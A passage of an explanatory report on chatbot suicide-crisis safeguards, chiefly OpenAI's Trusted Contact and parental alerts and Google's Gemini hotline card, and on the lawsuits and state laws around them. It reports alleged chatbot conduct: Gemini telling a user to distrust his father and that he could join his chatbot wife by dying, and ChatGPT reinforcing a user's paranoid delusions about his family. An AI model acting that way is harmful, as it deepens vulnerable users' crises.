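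Adults choose their own contact, but that person may also be a cause of their distress. A woman might name her boyfriend in May and want to die because of him in October. Leaving the transcript out of the alert protects her privacy, but he can still imagine what she wrote about him. Staff who read the conversation could notice that he is part of the crisis and withhold the alert, but OpenAI hasn't published any rule telling them to do so.

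Teenagers have less choice, because only the linked parent or guardian can receive their alerts. If a boy tells ChatGPT that his father beats him and that he wants to die, an alert could go to his father. OpenAI's help page describes no exception for this case, and it doesn't mention warning the boy first, which Trusted Contact does for adults.

Human reviewers can remove many false alarms. The made-up detector described earlier raised 11,335 alarms per million users, of which 12% were right. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the real crises (assumed figures again), OpenAI would send about 1,700 alerts, and 71% of them would be right. The reviewers would also miss 135 people in crisis, in addition to the 150 the detector missed.

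ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February. If 1% of them enrolled and the detector performed as in the example, reviewers would have about 100,000 conversations to read a week, or 600 an hour. At ten minutes each, OpenAI would need 100 reviewers on duty at all times. The company probably sets a much higher threshold, since it describes its review team as small.

A correct alert can also come too late to help. Even if OpenAI meets its one-hour target, Ruth may be asleep, at work or in another city. OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature alone for their safety.

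Jonathan Gavalas's case combines several of these problems. He talked to Gemini aloud, and as of September, Trusted Contact didn't work with ChatGPT's voice feature. The obvious person to name was his father, whom Gemini had allegedly told him not to trust. A trigger based on suicide wouldn't have been set off by his armed trip to the storage area near the Miami airport, three days before his death. OpenAI's separate process for threats to other people might have responded to the trip if it had detected that he meant the mission literally.

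### Whether a chatbot should alert anyone

The main argument for alerts is that they don't depend on the suicidal person to seek help. Once alerted, Ruth can call Daniel even if he would never have called anyone himself. A hotline card only helps if the person uses it, and most people in the Koko and ResourceBot studies didn't report using a crisis service after seeing one offered.

Some people who have been suicidal want this option. Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, held focus groups with members of its peer support groups. They liked the idea of choosing someone while they were thinking clearly. But they had already joined a support group, so they were probably more willing than most to let others help.

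OpenAI also cites expert guidance that social connection protects people against suicide. This is a good reason to want Ruth to call, but it doesn't show that a call prompted by a software company has the same effect as one she makes unprompted. No published study appears to have compared the two.

Supporters can also point to human therapists. Axios wrote that a therapist would have had to report that Rottenberg was a danger to herself, and ChatGPT did not. But a therapist knows the patient, can ask follow-up questions and can decide whom to call, while OpenAI's reviewers have only a conversation and one name.

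The first objection is privacy, because people tell a chatbot things on the expectation that no human is listening, and human review breaks that expectation. OpenAI doesn't share the transcript, but the alert reveals that Daniel has talked about suicide, and he can't take that back if the reviewers were wrong. For adults, consent answers this objection, since Daniel switched the feature on, chose who would be alerted, and is told about each review beforehand.

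The second objection is that alerts will lead people to stop talking about their distress. There is indirect evidence for this, since many Koko users were reluctant to contact a crisis service because they feared the police. A girl who knows that ChatGPT may alert her mother might use vaguer words, unlink her account or switch to a chatbot that alerts nobody. Her mother would then get no alert, and the girl might not be referred to a hotline either. Nobody has published data on how often this happens, though OpenAI could check whether users write less about distress after they enroll.

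Trusted Contact seems worth having for adults, because the people who bear most of its risks have agreed to them. The same argument wouldn't justify alerting an adult's family without permission. Alerts to parents are a harder case. A 13-year-old can't weigh the risks as an adult can, but parents can't help if they don't know something is wrong. The alerts would be easier to defend if OpenAI warned the teenager first and published a rule for cases where the parent is the danger.

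### Later changes to ChatGPT

A week after launching Trusted Contact, OpenAI described a way to connect warning signs across separate chats. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model writes short "safety summaries" when it detects signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only if relevant to a serious safety concern.

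OpenAI reported that safe replies improved by 50% in its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, however, it had estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the new test was presumably harder, or the 50% refers to something else, such as the fall in failures. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and an error could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as suicidal in later chats.

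Most of the other changes concerned teenagers. In July, OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to a note added to *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian version of its parental controls post. In August it launched a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users are moved to it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if software estimates that they are under 18. This version shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules closely resemble Google's for Gemini. OpenAI also added parental alerts about eating disorders.

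The automatic switch doesn't link a parent's account. A 15-year-old who signs up alone gets the stricter rules, but nobody gets an alert.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did significantly better than earlier models on tests in which the danger is clear only from the conversation as a whole. It also reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm tests for users under 18.

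In October, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after its tests found failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A year earlier, one of the organization's directors had called ChatGPT's parental controls "a good starting point". The group had also given its lowest rating to Google's AI search features in July, so its ratings are not evidence that OpenAI's longer list of protections has made its product safe for children.

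### The two companies compared

| | Gemini, April 7, 2026 | ChatGPT, April 7, 2026 | Gemini, early December 2026 | ChatGPT, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline card | New one-touch card: call, text, chat or website | Local hotline referrals | No change announced | Local referrals, including a panel with 988 |
| Detection | Model training; no details | Model training and separate monitoring software | No further details | Also safety summaries across chats |
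| Human review | None described for crises | Linked teenagers | None described for crises | Also adults with a Trusted Contact |
| Alerts to others | None | Parents of linked teenagers, for self-harm | None launched; parental alerts apparently in development | Parents, now also for eating disorders and bans over violence; an adult's Trusted Contact |
| Teen accounts | Limits on companionship and intimate language; parents can block the app | Optional link to a parent, with extra content limits | No change announced to these rules | Automatic teen version; link to a parent still optional |
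| Published figures | None on crisis detection or replies | Estimates of how common crises are; test scores for replies | None on crisis detection or replies | More test scores; none on the number or accuracy of alerts |

The two products' safeguards were more alike in April than they are now. Google arguably had the better hotline card, since its one-touch design offered four ways to get help. OpenAI was ahead on alerts for teenagers and on published figures. It has since extended its alerts to adults, while Google has announced no comparable change to the April features.

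The table compares the features each company has announced, not how well they work. Liao and colleagues found fewer seriously harmful conversations with GPT-5.5 than with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they graded the chatbots' replies, so the result can't be attributed to Trusted Contact or parental alerts. The practical difference may still be small for most adults. An adult who hasn't enrolled in Trusted Contact gets hotline referrals and chatbot replies from either company, and nobody else hears about the conversation unless the user tells them.

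## Lawsuits, laws and the reasons companies act

OpenAI launched its parental controls 34 days after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued it over his suicide, and Google announced the hotline card 34 days after Joel Gavalas sued it. The matching number is a coincidence, but the order of events suggests that companies add safeguards when families sue them. Whether that's true depends on how seriously the suits threaten the companies and what other pressures they faced at the time.

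### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful death suit over a chatbot. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after heavy use of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. She sued both the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. According to Fortune (2026), lawyers in suits like hers claim that the app's founders developed its underlying technology while working at Google. In August 2024, Google rehired both founders and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. One of them, Noam Shazeer, went on to co-lead Gemini.

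In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead, including the wrongful death claim. She dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say the judge found sufficient their allegations that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew about the harms. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.

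Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. Seven more suits followed on November 6. Four were over the deaths of people aged 17 to 48, and three were brought by people who say ChatGPT harmed them psychologically. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy put these eight suits and four others into one coordinated proceeding and paused them all until a single judge could take over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco County Superior Court, 2026). OpenAI had supported the move. Raine's father had opposed it, presumably because his case was the oldest and would have to wait for the rest.

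The coordinated proceeding doesn't appear to have produced any ruling on liability by early December, and it is still growing. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expects will join the proceeding. One concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about philosophy for three months.

One of the 12 original cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case because the state case would cover the same issues. He refused on April 13, 2026, according to Daily Journal's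 *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that a duty to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about the risks of self-harm and of violence towards others.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, with a different kind of claim. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety for a harmful product. This should worry any company that announces safeguards, because a state can compare the announcement with how the product behaves. It also gives companies a reason to keep announcements vague, and Google's April post contains hardly any claim that an attorney general could check.

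### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The families mainly claim design defect, failure to warn and negligence. A company is strictly liable for a design defect, so the plaintiff doesn't have to show carelessness, only that the design made the product dangerous and that this caused the harm. Under California law, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits.

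Raine's parents use the consumer test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article. The test is awkward for a technology this new because many people have no settled idea of how safe a chatbot should be. Soelberg's estate has a plausible answer, which is that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions about the user's own family.

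The other test usually depends on whether the company could have built a safer product at a reasonable cost. The Raine complaint points out that OpenAI already uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This shows that blocking was technically possible, but not that it would have been safer, because cutting off a suicidal teenager might do harm that refusing to print song lyrics does not.

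A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that a company knew or should have known about and didn't disclose. The plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have made a difference, which is hard when the user was deeply attached to the chatbot. Joel Gavalas has unusually good evidence here because Gemini had told his son that it had safeguards to keep their conversations safe.

Negligence is about the company's conduct, so it suits allegations like the one about the 38 flags on Gavalas's account, where the question is what a careful company would have done after the tenth or twentieth flag. Four of the first eight OpenAI suits also argue negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). This doctrine treats breaking a law meant to protect people as carelessness in itself. The lawyers cite California's laws on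 assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter. The argument based on the assisted suicide law looks weak, because that law punishes people who deliberately help or encourage a suicide, and it's hard to find that intention in a company whose software wrote the words.

Google says that product liability law doesn't apply to Gemini because that law was made for tangible things. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it. By that standard, a missing age check or an ignored flag could be a defect. It is much less clear whether a message telling a man that he can join his chatbot wife by dying would count as a defect or as an expressed idea, and such messages are the core of the Gavalas case.

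### Speech, cause and Section 230

The First Amendment has often protected publishers from suits like these. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Osbourne's records. In 1991 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia, although two readers who relied on it needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. Google makes a similar argument in the Gavalas case, and the judge must follow the federal appeals court's precedents.

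But Gemini wrote its messages for one man, in reply to what he had just told it, while a record plays the same songs to everyone. A court could accept that those messages are speech and still compare them to one person urging another to die, which the First Amendment doesn't always protect. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself.

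Joel Gavalas's lawyers told the judge in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). In the Garcia case, Judge Conway had some sympathy for this view. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported, but she was ruling at an early stage and could have changed her mind.

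Taken literally, the argument that a chatbot's output isn't speech is too broad, because the First Amendment might then not stop a state from forbidding chatbots to criticize its governor. The lawyers' other argument, that the Constitution doesn't protect dangerous design choices, is narrower and safer. It gained some indirect support in August 2026, when a federal court ruled that addictive social media feeds aren't protected speech, according to EPIC (2026), an advocacy group on the winning side. But a feed is easier to separate from its content than a chatbot is. A company can turn off endless scrolling without changing any posts, while stopping Gemini from endorsing a delusion requires changing what it writes.

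The defendants also argue that they didn't cause the deaths. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so they didn't consider someone else's earlier wrong to be the legal cause of the death. They have made exceptions, for instance where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental state that led to it.

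Raine's history doesn't by itself defeat his parents' case. In California, a plaintiff generally has to show only that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a harm can have several such factors. The 100 referrals could help either side, as evidence that ChatGPT directed him to help or that it repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations went on. The hotline referrals Google emphasizes in the Gavalas case could be used against it in the same way.

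Foreseeability also matters, because a company that publishes an estimate of how many of its users may be planning suicide can't easily say that a suicide took it by surprise. It can still say that it didn't foresee what a particular user would do. OpenAI makes this argument in a Florida suit over a university shooting, saying that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is weaker when a user has told the chatbot that he wants to die and the company's software has flagged it.

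When liability depends on what a company knew, the company has a reason not to look for users in crisis. A good crisis detector creates evidence that the company knew a user was at risk, so it can no longer plead ignorance as easily as a company that never looked. In negligence cases, courts only partly correct this by considering what the company should have known.

Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, is probably the weakest of the main defenses, because it covers information that comes from someone else and a chatbot composes its own replies. No court appears to have held that it protects such replies. Google would have a somewhat better argument for AI Overview, which summarizes other people's web pages, than for the messages Gemini wrote during a two-month romantic exchange with a user.

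### What the social media verdict adds

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. According to KQED, her lawyers avoided Section 230 by arguing product liability and negligence instead of blaming the companies for particular posts. The judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

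That $6 million is a trivial sum for companies of this size, but the case was among the first of thousands, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025). A thousand such verdicts would cost $6 billion. Google, which owns YouTube, was one of the defendants that lost, so when it announced the hotline card it already knew that a jury could hold a company liable for its product's design.

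The verdict doesn't bind the judges in the chatbot cases, who still have to decide whether such claims may reach a jury. But it showed that jurors were willing to blame a company's design for a young person's mental illness even though many other things in her life could have contributed. That should make companies more willing to settle, as Google did with Garcia.

### The laws in California and New York

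Two states already require the companies behind some chatbots to have a plan for responding to suicidal users. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that state's law, SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The law holds responsible the company that makes such a chatbot available to a user in the state.

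| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |
| Which chatbots | Those capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Those designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship |
| Duty in a crisis | A published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including a referral to a crisis service if the user expresses such thoughts | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service |
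| Reminders that it is an AI | If a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors | At the start, and every three hours in long conversations |
| Reports to the state | Yearly from July 1, 2027 | None |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |

In California, an injured person can ask for a court order and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Another California State Assembly analysis notes that the company may also have to pay the winner's legal fees. Few lawyers would take a case worth $1,000 without that provision.

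Neither law sets a standard for accuracy, so a company could have a protocol, publish it where required, and still miss a third of crises. The referral duty starts only when the user expresses suicidal thoughts, which might have been late in a conversation like the one Gavalas had. The other half of California's duty fits his case better because it covers what the chatbot itself writes about suicide.

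Each year, companies will have to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data, which could be useful to researchers. If Gemini falls under the law, the reports could produce the first official count of how often Google refers users to a crisis service, but they won't show how many referrals were false alarms or how many people the system missed.

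It is unclear whether Gemini falls under the law. Google presents it as a general assistant, and the law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. Gemini would have difficulty meeting the "only" condition, because it can help with a spreadsheet but can also discuss a user's divorce by voice and remember last week's conversation. California's definition also depends on what a system is capable of, and the Gavalas log is strong evidence that Gemini was capable of sustaining a relationship. On the plain wording, the Gemini app is probably covered. Google has more room to argue that Gemini falls outside New York's definition, which depends on what the system was designed to do.

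AI Mode is a harder case because it's part of a search engine, and someone who looks up a train time isn't in a relationship with it. But Emma allegedly used it very differently, and her lawyers at the EdTech Law Center are relying partly on the California law. Her case could produce one of the first rulings on whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion. It might also fail because Emma lives in North Carolina, and California courts usually presume that the state's laws don't apply to events elsewhere. Her parents can answer that Google made its decisions about the product in California. Joel Gavalas can't use the law because his son died three months before it took effect.

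### The federal inquiry

There is no comparable federal law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet and six other companies to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how they test and monitor the effects of companion-style chatbots on children and teenagers. The other six were Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission was collecting information for a study, so the orders didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They still put pressure on the companies, because having to describe safety testing to a regulator gives a company a reason to do it, and the answers can lead to an investigation.

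The White House has worked against some state laws. It called a Utah bill that would have made AI developers disclose their child safety plans "unfixable", according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*. In the same article, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, argued that the lawsuits could lead to narrow but concrete rules, such as a requirement to test models for specific harms before release.

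### Whether the Gavalas suit caused the April features

The best evidence that the suit caused the features is Google's statement on the day Joel Gavalas filed it. A spokesperson promised to "continue to improve our safeguards and invest in this vital work", according to Bloomberg Government. Five weeks later, Google announced improved safeguards and a $30 million investment. Similarly, on the day Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

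The word "continue" suggests instead that Google was building on earlier work. It already had a "Help is available" panel in Gemini and hotline information in Search. It also seems unlikely that a large company could consult clinicians, design and test a new card, agree on a three-year grant program and expand a partnership with ReflexAI in 34 days. A team could redesign one panel in that time, but most of the package was probably under way before March 4.

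Google had several other reasons to act. The federal inquiry had been running since September. New York's law took effect in November and California's in January, and both require a referral to a crisis service. OpenAI had made its largest changes in the autumn, and Anthropic described its own crisis banner in December. Google settled the Character.AI cases in January, and the Los Angeles jury ruled against YouTube in March.

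The announcement's contents slightly favor some of these explanations over others. The hotline card closely matches what the state laws require, while the post omits much of what the Gavalas suit is about, such as romantic personas for adults. The training against false beliefs matches the complaint, but newspapers had reported on chatbots and delusions for months before the suit.

The state laws don't explain the timing very well either. If Google thought Gemini was covered, it should have had its protocol ready by January 1, and it may have believed the old panel was enough. The protections for minors fit the federal inquiry, which is about children, but they were in place before April.

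The pressures are also hard to separate. After Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company added safeguards, which made Google look slow and gave anyone suing Google an example of a safer design. So lawsuits may have had a large effect on Gemini even if the Gavalas suit had a small one. By April 2026, courts had ruled on very little about chatbots beyond the early decision in the Garcia case, so fear of future rulings is a better explanation for why companies acted than the court rulings credited by the experts KQED mentions.

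The suit probably affected the timing and prominence of Google's announcement, and it may have made the training against false beliefs a higher priority. Google would probably have released something like the hotline card in 2026 anyway. Design documents or launch schedules dated before March 4 could settle the matter, and Joel Gavalas's lawyers could ask for them if the case survives Google's motion to dismiss.

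### Later repairs as evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 mostly prevents the plaintiffs' lawyers from showing a jury the April announcement and arguing that Google had admitted its old safeguards were inadequate. When a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning.

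The rule exists mainly to avoid punishing repairs. A shopkeeper who fixes a broken step after a customer falls makes the next customer safer, but he might leave the step broken if fixing it could make him lose the lawsuit. A repair is also weak evidence of fault, because people often make things safer after accidents nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

The rule has exceptions. A plaintiff can use a later measure to challenge a witness's testimony, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. If a Google engineer testified that Gemini couldn't have shown a one-touch card in October 2025, the plaintiff's lawyers could bring up the April 2026 card. Google can avoid this by not disputing that the card was possible, which would be sensible.

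The rule also protects repairs more than explanations of what went wrong. Federal courts have often admitted a company's own analysis of a failure because it isn't a repair. So Google could announce a new card at little legal risk, but a frank account of why the old panel had failed might have been shown to a jury. That may be part of the reason the April post doesn't mention any lawsuits or earlier failures. This is unfortunate, since other developers could learn more from such an account than from the new card.

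California's version, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, is narrower. It bars later safety measures as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it doesn't apply to strict liability claims. The plaintiff blamed an accident on an aluminum gearbox, and the court let him show that the manufacturer had later switched to iron. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep a repair from being used as evidence.

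This gives both sides a reason to care which court hears a case. The Gavalas suit is in federal court, so Rule 407 applies. The coordinated OpenAI cases are in state court, where the families may be able to use parental controls and other later safeguards to support their design-defect claims. If a judge sends Emma's case back to state court, her parents could try to use Google's later changes to AI Mode and its school products in the same way.

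The harms alleged in both Gemini suits came before the April features, so a verdict for or against Google in either case would be about the older safeguards. A court would judge the hotline card itself only if someone sued over harm that happened in the Gemini app after April 7. Rule 407 wouldn't bar evidence about the card in that case, because the card would have been part of the product the person was using.
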